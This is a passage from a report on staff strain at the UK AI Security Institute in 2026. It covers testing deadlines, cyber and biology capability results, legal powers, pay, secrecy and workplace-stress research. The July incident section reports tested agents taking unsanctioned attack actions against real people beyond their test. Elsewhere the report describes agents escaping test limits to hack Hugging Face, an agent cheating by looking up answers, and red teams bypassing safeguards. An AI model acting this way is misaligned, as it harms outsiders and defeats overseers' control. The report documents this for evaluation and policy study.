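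| Kimi K3 | 23 July (joint results with CAISI) | At least 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 September (release) | 54 |

The list is incomplete. The Institute's July studies also covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.8, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 28 May, and Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 24 July. The Institute's list has no post about either, so it is unclear whether the Institute tested them. It probably did test Mythos 5 before release, because ITPro reported that Anthropic left the Institute out for the first time in September, when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

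Entries in the spring were 16 to 27 days apart. The Institute had already tested about 30 models by the end of 2025, over a period that Hurel and colleagues give as two years. That is about one every 24 days, so the spring pace was roughly the same as before. The public record gives stronger evidence that the work per test has grown than that the number of tests has increased.

The European standard window of twenty business days, or 28 calendar days, is longer than any of the gaps between the spring dates. If developers had followed it, each deadline would have been less tight, but the Institute would have had to test several models at once.

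The gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra was longer, but only five days into it the Institute discovered the July incident. The Institute tested Astra before its release and published a further study of the model on 28 September. Three days later it described recent security changes to its testing environment and the work that remained. It is not publicly known how much of this work fell to the same people.

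## What the cyber and biology teams were finding

The newspaper's sources also blamed alarm at what the models could do, and accounts of the article describe the cyber and biology researchers as particularly worried. The cyber team publishes enough for outsiders to follow roughly what its members saw over the year, but the chemistry and biology team publishes much less.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

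AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate at 50% on apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience, up from under 9% two years earlier. During 2025 staff also saw a model complete an expert-level task for the first time. Some results were still reassuring, since models struggled to carry out attacks with many stages, even on a mock network.

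In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, averaged 16.

GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Institute thought these skills came largely from general progress in programming and autonomous work, rather than from deliberate training in hacking. If that is right, any company that improves its coding assistant also makes it better at cyber attacks, and testers should expect stronger results from each new release.

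Anthropic then gave the Institute a newer version of Mythos Preview. The staff published the new version's results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed the whole attack.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
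| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" may be partly luck. The other result is harder to dismiss, because no model had previously finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in that network's ordinary office computers. According to the AI Security Institute's list of posts, staff had published results from two custom-built ranges by 23 March. Less than two months later, one model had completed both ranges they were using.

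### How the Institute measures the pace

The cyber team also tracks what it calls a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It first estimates how long each task in a fixed set would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The team then runs each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

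The team fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 the curve gave a doubling time of eight months, implying that the time horizon grows about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 the team had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, implying almost sixfold growth a year. The Institute published the new estimate in May, so staff knew about the acceleration some three months before the public did.

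Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. A rough extrapolation from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon gives about 28 minutes by April 2026 if the horizon doubles every eight months, and about 40 if it doubles every 4.7 months. The true trend could have been somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its day. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the team lifted the token limit.

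Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. The Institute therefore couldn't tell how far the two models' abilities extended, or whether the models marked a new trend or a one-off jump. The earlier estimate of 4.7 months is more robust. Leaving out any one model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and figures from METR, the non-profit evaluator, imply 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

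The cyber team also studied how soon such abilities reach open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove. Through most of 2025 the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that two recent Chinese models had narrowed the gap to between 4 and 7 months. A tester who saw a worrying result in a closed model could therefore expect a freely available model to produce a similar one within a year.

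### Biology and chemistry

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the Institute's broadest public account of its biology and chemistry results, though it only covers models released up to October 2025. AISI tested them on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for each science. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists, which is a score of roughly 61%.

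Advice on experiments that have gone wrong is closer to the help a beginner would need. A model first beat human experts at giving this advice in mid-2024. By December 2025 every frontier model the Institute tested could beat them, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. From mid-2025, models also outperformed experts at answering beginners' questions about photographs from the laboratory.

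The Institute also measured what people could do with this help. In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable version (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about one in three would succeed with a model. That would be a large improvement, though less than a 4.7-fold increase in the success rate, but writing a workable procedure is easier than carrying it out.

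AISI reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It published no figures for this. More determined participants may have both consulted the model more and done better for other reasons. The models also had clear limits. For instance, they could manage parts of one computer-based design task but struggled to complete it from start to finish.

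Safeguards against biological misuse had improved. The red team needed ten minutes to break the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. It still found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested.

The newest findings came out on 26 October 2026, about five weeks after the newspaper article. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biology software from published descriptions. Four agents had training data and 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Each agent attempted each of three tools three times with the full scientific paper and three times with only its abstract.

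All four agents matched or nearly matched the simplest tool on the researchers' main measure. On the tool of middling complexity, the best agent beat the original's score, while the weakest reached at most 82% of it. None clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One agent appeared to succeed because it cheated by looking up known answers instead of building the software. An attempt cost between about $13 and $31 on average, so almost anyone could afford repeated attempts.

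These scores overstate what the agents achieved. Each one measured a single function, which the agents could improve while neglecting the original tool's other functions. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence that some agents remembered details of the public software from their training. The study did not test whether anyone could use the rebuilt tools to cause harm.

A second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), concerned openly released biology models. Researchers left hazardous material out of the training data, which weakened the models in the hazardous area without damaging their other abilities. However, the AI Security Institute cautioned that the protection may not last if somebody trains the model further. Together, the two studies suggest that two plausible ways of keeping dangerous tools from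 people who would misuse them are weaker than they appear.

The Institute's list of posts has no other biology or chemistry study from 2026. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the team gives its findings directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Whatever alarmed the biology researchers in September may therefore be unpublished, and if so, outsiders can't judge whether the alarm was reasonable. One of the four agents in the October papers ran on Claude Opus 5, whose system card dates from late July, so some of the staff were probably working on the study in the weeks before the article appeared.

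### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July 2026, the Institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The cyber staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Within minutes the team in charge began reviewing the agent's activity, and soon found that the agent had acted against real people outside the test. The Institute declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

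The agents' actions dated back to Saturday 25 July, so some went unnoticed over a weekend. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. The Institute acknowledged that it had once judged the risk of giving agents internet access to be acceptable, and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Colleagues probably knew whose decisions these were.

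Reviewing every run with automated searches and specialists' reading, staff found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs therefore went wrong. The 19 actions were not independent, though. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

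Staff then had to notify GitHub, the software-hosting site where some of the activity took place, and the other affected parties. They worked with GitHub to clear up what the agents had left there and to warn its users. Evaluators do not normally have to tell strangers that their own test has targeted them. Staff also began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and started to arrange an independent review by METR. The Institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery.

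The work continued through August and September. The Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority. The Institute could not resume most of its evaluation activity until the week of 1 October. The pause may have given some testers a rest from running evaluations, but it also took people away from their usual work. During the pause, the Institute was also testing GPT-6 Astra before its release.

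AISI cautioned that the test settings were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. The public cannot get the models in that form. In some runs, faulty instructions had also misled the agent about the task. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the Institute's own systems. Staff could not tell whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

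The faulty instructions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The lack of harm was also partly luck. The Institute acknowledged that in several cases only vigilant outsiders had stopped the agents, and by a narrow margin.

No public account found so far links the incident to the sick leave. The incident happened eight weeks before the newspaper article, but nobody has said publicly when the absences began, and some could have started before 28 July. The incident did create urgent, unplanned work, which is a common source of strain.

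The cyber researchers soon had more results of the same kind. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 23 October it published another study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

### Do the findings justify alarm?

AISI called the agents' behaviour in the incident "possible, sustained, and new", and said it had not expected anything so severe. The incident came a week after the Institute published its study of cheating. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough. By October AISI was arguing, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that AI progress had outpaced several of the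 practices used to manage its risks.

The case against alarm is that these tests make attacks unusually easy. AISI gave the model initial access to the simulated networks and told it to attack. The networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly protected company network once somebody had given it access, but not that it could break into a well-defended bank.

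Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* made a similar argument about the July incident, saying that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves but that people can easily set them up to run an attack. Anthropic found a comparable pattern in four separate incidents involving its own models, all in cyber evaluations built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched a very large collection of transcripts and found no other case as serious.

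In biology, it is unclear whether good answers from AI help a beginner in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes mixed evidence that AI helps with physical laboratory work and stronger evidence that it helps with tasks on a computer. In one 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Two earlier experiments on planning found no significant benefit, but at least one used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

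Much of this disagreement is about what the tests are for. The Institute uses permissive settings to measure the most a model can do, and the results are weak evidence of how often it will do harm when an ordinary customer uses it. But switching off the filters is less artificial than it sounds, because the red team has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. The limit on tokens in the time-horizon tests also makes models look weaker than they are. The lack of defenders in the tests is a more serious objection, and the Institute has said it will build defended networks to address it.

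The evidence for rapid progress in hacking is strong, since it comes from several kinds of test and roughly agrees with METR's figures, but the evidence that current models are dangerous in ordinary use is much weaker. Knowing more about the caveats would probably not have calmed the cyber researchers, because they had written most of them and had chosen the permissive settings themselves. They could accept every caveat and still worry about the next model, especially since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outpaced both trends the team had estimated.

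## Staffing, pay and powers: what limits the Institute's control over its workload

When the Institute has too much work, it can ask for more time, hire more people or turn work away, but only to a limited extent. AI companies decide when its testers get a model, and they also compete for the people it wants to hire. Secrecy makes it harder to share out the work or talk about it. There is good public evidence about the Institute's powers, but much less about its staffing and secrecy.

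### Access by consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it one. If a developer offers three days of access, the Institute can either accept them or go without. It also cannot block a release, whatever it finds.

Companies have not always cooperated. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was concerned in 2024 by reports that the Institute could not get some models before release, despite companies' promises at Bletchley Park. Access later became routine enough that it was news when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

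A larger interruption followed within days. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the Institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a US official as saying this was "because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the Institute.

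The White House then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on a Telegraph story of 11 October, said that American developers could again share models with the Institute early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

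Losing access probably both eased and added to the strain on staff. They had fewer urgent tests to run, although the Institute had in any case paused most of its evaluations until the week of 1 October because of the July incident. But for staff who already felt powerless, a second government now decided whether they could do their job. An American review could also shorten later tests. If a developer allowed two weeks for testing before a launch and US agencies used the first, the Institute would have only one week left.

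The request is unlikely to explain the absences, because it became public two or three days after the Financial Times article.

### What ministers promised

In January 2025 the government agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records the government's promise to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

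In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied in a written answer that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar answer that October. Under this approach, a financial regulator, for example, would deal with a bank's use of AI. This approach does little for the Institute, which does its most urgent work before anyone uses a model.

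In May 2026 an MP argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. The minister replied by listing existing rules and new powers over chatbots, and praised the Institute's international standing, according to Westminster Brief. That summer's security incidents made this position harder to defend. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By early August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

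Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that bills of this type very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused to back the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The bill would have done little to ease the Institute's testing schedule, because it concerned which systems anyone may build, while the Institute's difficulty is getting enough time to test systems before companies release them.

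Ministers still disagreed in October about how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 13 October that the government had announced changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, so the government had rejected the change that would have affected the testers most directly.

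### Would legal powers make the job easier?

The fullest official case for new powers is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. The committee praised the Institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the government's assessment of a model is worse than their own. It found ten gaps in British arrangements, among them no legal right to see a model, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

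The effect on testers would depend largely on how Parliament wrote the law. A right of access with no minimum testing time could increase their workload, because the Institute would have more models to test without more time to test them. A guaranteed window, like the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, would ease the deadlines. Requiring developers to produce their own safety evidence would move some of the work to them, although Institute staff would still have to check that evidence.

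A power to stop a release would address the complaint that testers can only watch, but it would also make their mistakes much more serious. If a false alarm could block a launch, the company's lawyers would examine every transcript and scoring decision, and staff would have to document their work to a higher standard. Some testers might prefer that responsibility to helplessness, but others would find it harder to live with.

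The voluntary arrangement has worked well in several respects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Developers have at times handed over models early or with safeguards removed, and have talked to the testers informally about the results. They can be open partly because a bad result carries no penalty. A company dealing with a regulator would have reason to provide only what the law required. Informal agreements are also quicker to change than an Act of Parliament, which is useful when the models change every few months.

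Reynolds objected that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law passed alone could restrict the country's access to technology made elsewhere (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said such a law was not something any one country could pass (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). A week earlier the Prime Minister had called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The committee was already collecting evidence on a global convention for 2027, but even if one is agreed, it will come too late to help with next month's tests.

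In September, trust between the Institute and the companies did not protect the Institute's access once the White House intervened. But a British law could not have obliged an American company to defy its own government either. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but the company could then choose not to sell it there, as Reynolds fears. Whether it would do so depends on how much the British market is worth to it and whether other countries set the same condition.

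His objection is much weaker against milder duties. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A similar British rule seems unlikely to drive them away.

### Recruitment, pay and turnover

A hiring appeal in September 2026 called recruitment the Institute's bottleneck. The Institute's funding is secure and large for a body of its kind, so it is mainly short of people who can do the work and are willing to do it for the government.

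One empty post can add a lot to everyone else's week. In the made-up schedule used earlier, six people shared 240 hours of work, or 40 hours each. Five people would have to work 48 hours each, and four would have to work 60. The increase is the same whether the missing person has resigned, was never hired or is off sick. Sick leave caused by overwork can therefore lead to more overwork. Managers can break the cycle by cutting the test, but they may be reluctant to if the model looks dangerous.

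Bringing in a replacement is slow. A specialist in virology or network attacks has to apply, pass security checks and learn the Institute's tools, and the experienced staff who interview and train new recruits also have models to test. Since May 2024, the Institute has gained a net average of about 28 technical researchers a year. If 15% of its technical researchers had also left each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have needed to hire nearly 40 a year to grow at that rate.

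The Institute pays technical staff unusually well for government. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered them total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. At the lowest level, the base salary was about £36,000 and an allowance for technical skills made up the rest. The total was roughly double what the same civil service grade would normally earn. Anthropic's advertisements for research jobs in San Francisco that year often started at around $300,000, before any shares. Pay there is higher than in London, and all these figures may have risen since, but a senior tester could earn far more by moving to an AI company. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the Institute has been effective at bringing leading technical people into government.

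Low pay relative to the industry affects who stays, though it doesn't make anyone ill by itself. People who turn down twice the pay usually believe the work is important, and they may find it harder than others to leave a transcript unread at the end of the day. This is a guess about motives, and no staff survey is available to test it.

The Institute's turnover rate is not public either. The visible changes are at the top, where three people have served as director since 2024. On 23 September 2026, a day or two after the newspaper story, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step down as chief technology officer to become the Institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Staff lost their technical head weeks after getting a new director. Such changes can unsettle people, but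 they don't show how many testers resign.

The Institute has some control over its workload. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and advise it not to become a research funder. It already funds outside alignment research, builds software for other organisations and tests public models that have no launch deadline. This work has value, and ministers want some of it, but not all of it has to happen in the same month as a major test. The sources who blamed the testing schedule were describing outside pressure, which decisions inside government about the staff's other work could have made worse.

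### What secrecy does to support

Security clearance is the government's check that someone can be trusted with sensitive information. Restrictions on what that person can disclose come from the Official Secrets Acts, civil service rules, employment contracts and agreements with developers, not from the clearance itself. They can cover an unreleased model's existence and abilities, the developer's plans and any finding that would help an attacker.

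No public source found so far describes how these rules affect support among the Institute's staff, so what follows is inference. Colleagues are normally the easiest people to talk to about a bad day, but because of the access lists and code names, somebody on a small biology test might have only a few people to discuss a result with. If those people were equally alarmed, talking to them might not help much. It is also awkward to confide in a team leader who sets the deadline.

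Staff can tell friends and partners that work is exhausting, but not why a particular result was frightening. News reports about AI in September were alarming enough that a tester's family might well have asked about the work, and an evasive answer could have worried them more than an honest one.

Most treatment for stress concerns sleep, working hours, thoughts and relationships, and a patient can discuss all of these without naming a model or a pathogen. A counsellor can begin with a statement like "I found out something at work that scares me and I can't tell anyone." Treatment may be harder when the fear itself is the subject, because a therapist who doesn't know the finding can't easily judge whether the fear is exaggerated. Counsellors with security clearance would help, but there is no public information on whether the Institute has any.

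Some staff may also worry that seeking help will endanger their clearance. The most thorough form of vetting covers health as well as money and relationships. People may fear losing clearance even though a mental health problem is not an automatic bar and hiding one may look worse than reporting it. The reported counselling shows that some staff did get help despite the secrecy.

### The American comparison

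CAISI, the Institute's US counterpart, does similar work under different conditions. Its staff should also show strain if government testing itself is the cause, but less of it if the cause is conditions specific to Britain.

CAISI has had an unstable two years. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. News outlets reported that month that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". A proper comparison would need reliable figures for its staff numbers and later departures, which are not readily available.

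| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £66 million a year | Roughly $10 million due in 2026 |
| Basis of access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time to test Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight days | One week |
| New American models in late September 2026 | Had to wait | US agencies reviewed them first |

The Institute has more than eight times CAISI's funding, at about $1.30 to the pound. Neither has the formal power to block a release. Campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in a letter to Senate leaders that American oversight went only as far as the companies allowed. In the letter, published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, they asked for independent audits and mandatory safety standards.

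The American government has had more influence in practice than the letter suggests. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding in July which companies and organisations could use the newest models. OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, but the companies appear to have done as it asked. However, this influence belongs to the White House, and no public evidence shows that a CAISI tester's findings determine how it is used.

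The possible causes of strain lead to different predictions about how CAISI's staff compare with the Institute's. If the main problem is too few people, CAISI's staff should be worse off, since it has so much less money, unless it also attempts much less. If the problem is a lack of influence, they should be somewhat better off, because their government can at least get companies to hold a model back. If the test results wear people down, the two groups should be about equally affected, since they examine many of the same models.

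No public account found so far describes sick leave or counselling at CAISI, but this is weak evidence that its staff are well. CAISI is smaller, so it would have fewer absences to report. The United States also has no national equivalent of the British fit note, so an exhausted tester there might take annual leave or resign without ever counting as "signed off". Both organisations run short tests and depend on voluntary access to models, but the Institute's staff, unlike CAISI's, also face the possibility that a foreign government will tell the companies to stop sending them models.

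## What research says about stress in this kind of work, and whether the absences are unusual

Researchers have studied stress at work for about half a century and know fairly well which conditions make illness more likely. Some of those conditions match public information about the Institute. But that doesn't make its absences unusual, because among 100 to 250 employees, a few will probably be ill with stress in a given year, even in a well-run office.

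### How work can make people ill

The American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed in 1979 that heavy demands do most harm to workers with little control over how they meet them. He defined control as the authority to make decisions and the chance to use and develop skills. A surgeon and a worker on a fast assembly line both have demanding jobs, but the surgeon decides far more about the work. Karasek called jobs with high demands and low control "high strain". He expected jobs with high demands and high control, which he called "active", to be tiring but to help people learn. Other researchers later added support from colleagues and managers to the model, and predicted that health would be worst among people with high demands and neither control nor support.

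Testing at the Institute falls partly into each group. Staff have little say over when a model arrives or when the results are due, but they design their own experiments, build their own tools and work on problems that few people know how to solve. By Karasek's measure, that is a lot of control. A very short access window reduces that control, because a team with three days can do little except run its existing tests. The job could therefore be active for most of the year and high strain in the week before a release.

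The evidence for Karasek's theory is good, but the effect is moderate. In 2017 Ida Madsen and colleagues pooled published studies and unpublished data that followed workers over time. People in high-strain jobs were 77% more likely than others to develop clinical depression in the published studies, but only 27% more likely in the unpublished data. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the truth may be closer to the lower figure.

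The medical sociologist Johannes Siegrist argued in 1996 that people become ill when they put in a lot of effort and get too little back. He counted respect, job security and promotion as rewards, along with pay. The short version of his questionnaire has three questions about effort and seven about reward, each scored from 1 to 4. Because there are more questions about reward, researchers scale that score down:

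effort–reward ratio = effort score ÷ (reward score × 3/7)

A ratio above 1 means effort exceeds reward. Someone who scores 10 out of 12 for effort and 18 out of 28 for reward has a ratio of about 1.3. Reiner Rugulies and colleagues pooled eight long-term studies in 2017 and found that workers with an imbalance had about 1.5 times the risk of depressive disorders.

The Institute's testers could answer Siegrist's questions about pay either way, since they earn about twice the normal rate for their civil service grade but far less than they could at an AI company. Recognition may be scarcer, because they can't publish many of their results, and when a company quietly fixes a fault they found, hardly anyone knows who found it. Siegrist also thought some people are "overcommitted", meaning they can't stop thinking about work and underestimate how much it strains them. Some of those who turned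 down higher pay to join the Institute may be like this.

Repeated exposure to disturbing material can also cause illness. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has allowed a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder in people who never witnessed a terrible event but repeatedly dealt with the details at work, such as police officers who investigate child abuse. At the Institute, this most obviously applies to the criminal misuse team, which works on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, although how much of this material its members see is not public. Cyber researchers, by contrast, mostly read commands and logs. A biologist who gets a chatbot to write a recipe for a weapon may be terrified of what might happen, but most research on trauma concerns events that have already occurred.

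Moral injury is the distress people feel when they take part in, or cannot prevent, something they believe is wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in the 1990s from his work with American veterans of the Vietnam War, many of whom felt that their commanders had betrayed them. Researchers have since applied it to medical staff who could not give patients the care they needed. Moral injury is not a diagnosis, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

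A tester who reported a serious danger and then watched the company release the model anyway could suffer moral injury, but only if they believed the release was wrong. The accounts in the newspaper article describe alarm and exhaustion, not guilt or betrayal. The July incident is a more likely cause of moral injury, because staff who set up the tests may have felt responsible for what the agents did to real people.

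### The six standards for employers

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a simpler list for employers. HSE's *What are the Management Standards?* names six areas of work that are associated with poor health and more sickness absence when employers manage them badly:

- Demands: workload, working patterns and the working environment.
- Control: how much say people have in the way they do their work.
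- Support: encouragement and resources from the organisation, managers and colleagues.
- Relationships: how the employer prevents conflict and deals with unacceptable behaviour.
- Role: whether people understand their role and have conflicting ones.
- Change: how the organisation manages and communicates changes.

The table sets the public evidence about the Institute against each of them.

| Standard | Public evidence | Not public |
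|---|---|---|
| Demands | Short access windows, longer tests, more transcripts to read | Hours worked and leave taken |
| Control | Developers set the dates, but staff design the tests | Whether staff can cut a test or refuse extra work |
| Support | Reports of counselling; secrecy rules that limit whom staff can talk to | Who arranged the counselling and what managers did earlier |
| Relationships | None | Any complaints about conflict or bullying |
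| Role | The Institute advises and does not regulate | Whether staff find their own duties clear |
| Change | New department, new director and a pause in testing, all in about two months | Whether managers explained the changes and consulted staff |

The evidence on demands is less direct than it seems, even though it looks strongest. University of Oxford's *The HSE management standards* gives the fuller wording of the standard, which is that employees should say they can cope with their jobs and employers should set "adequate and achievable demands in relation to the agreed hours of work". The access windows show how long a team had, but not how much its managers expected it to finish. Even a three-day test could meet the standard if the list of tasks was short, and a three-week test would fail it if the list was impossible.

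The control standard covers how much control people have over their own work, so a tester's inability to stop a release doesn't count against the Institute under this standard. Feeling helpless about releases fits the idea of moral injury better.

HSE expects employers to explain the reasons for a change in good time, consult staff and tell them the timetable. Managers could hardly have consulted anyone before responding to the July incident, and a new Prime Minister is unlikely to consult a department's employees before breaking it up. Managers could still have explained what would happen to people's jobs. The public record covers the changes quite well but contains almost no information about how managers handled them.

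Because the standards depend so much on what employees say, outsiders cannot establish that the Institute failed any of them. The reported counselling suggests that some staff had support, but it doesn't show whether anyone had tried to reduce the strain beforehand. Business Quarter's *HSE targets prevention of work-related stress* (2026) described new research for the regulator, which found that employers rely too heavily on help that comes after somebody is already struggling, as counselling usually does.

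### Studies of people in similar jobs

No published study found so far covers the staff of a government AI testing body. The closest group is AI red-teamers, who often have to play the part of someone with bad intentions. Sachin Pendse and colleagues argued in 2025 that this can harm them in ways particular to the job, because they draw out the harmful material instead of just reviewing it. They compared red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggested borrowing the protections those professions use. They make a reasonable case that the risk exists, but they argue by comparison and give no rate of illness among red-teamers.

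There is more evidence about content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts for social media companies. In a study published in 2024, Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 of them and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content more often tended to be worse off. Supportive colleagues seemed to help, and so did hearing that the work was important. The researchers questioned people only once, so the results can't show that the content caused the distress. People who were already distressed might also remember seeing more distressing content.

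Much worse figures came from Kenya in 2024, when a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators. But they were suing over their working conditions, and healthy moderators had little reason to join the lawsuit. The diagnoses show that the work can do serious harm, but they don't establish how often it does.

Most of the Institute's staff see far fewer violent images than moderators do, and have better pay and more say over their work. The finding about colleagues may still apply to testers, because secrecy limits whom they can talk to.

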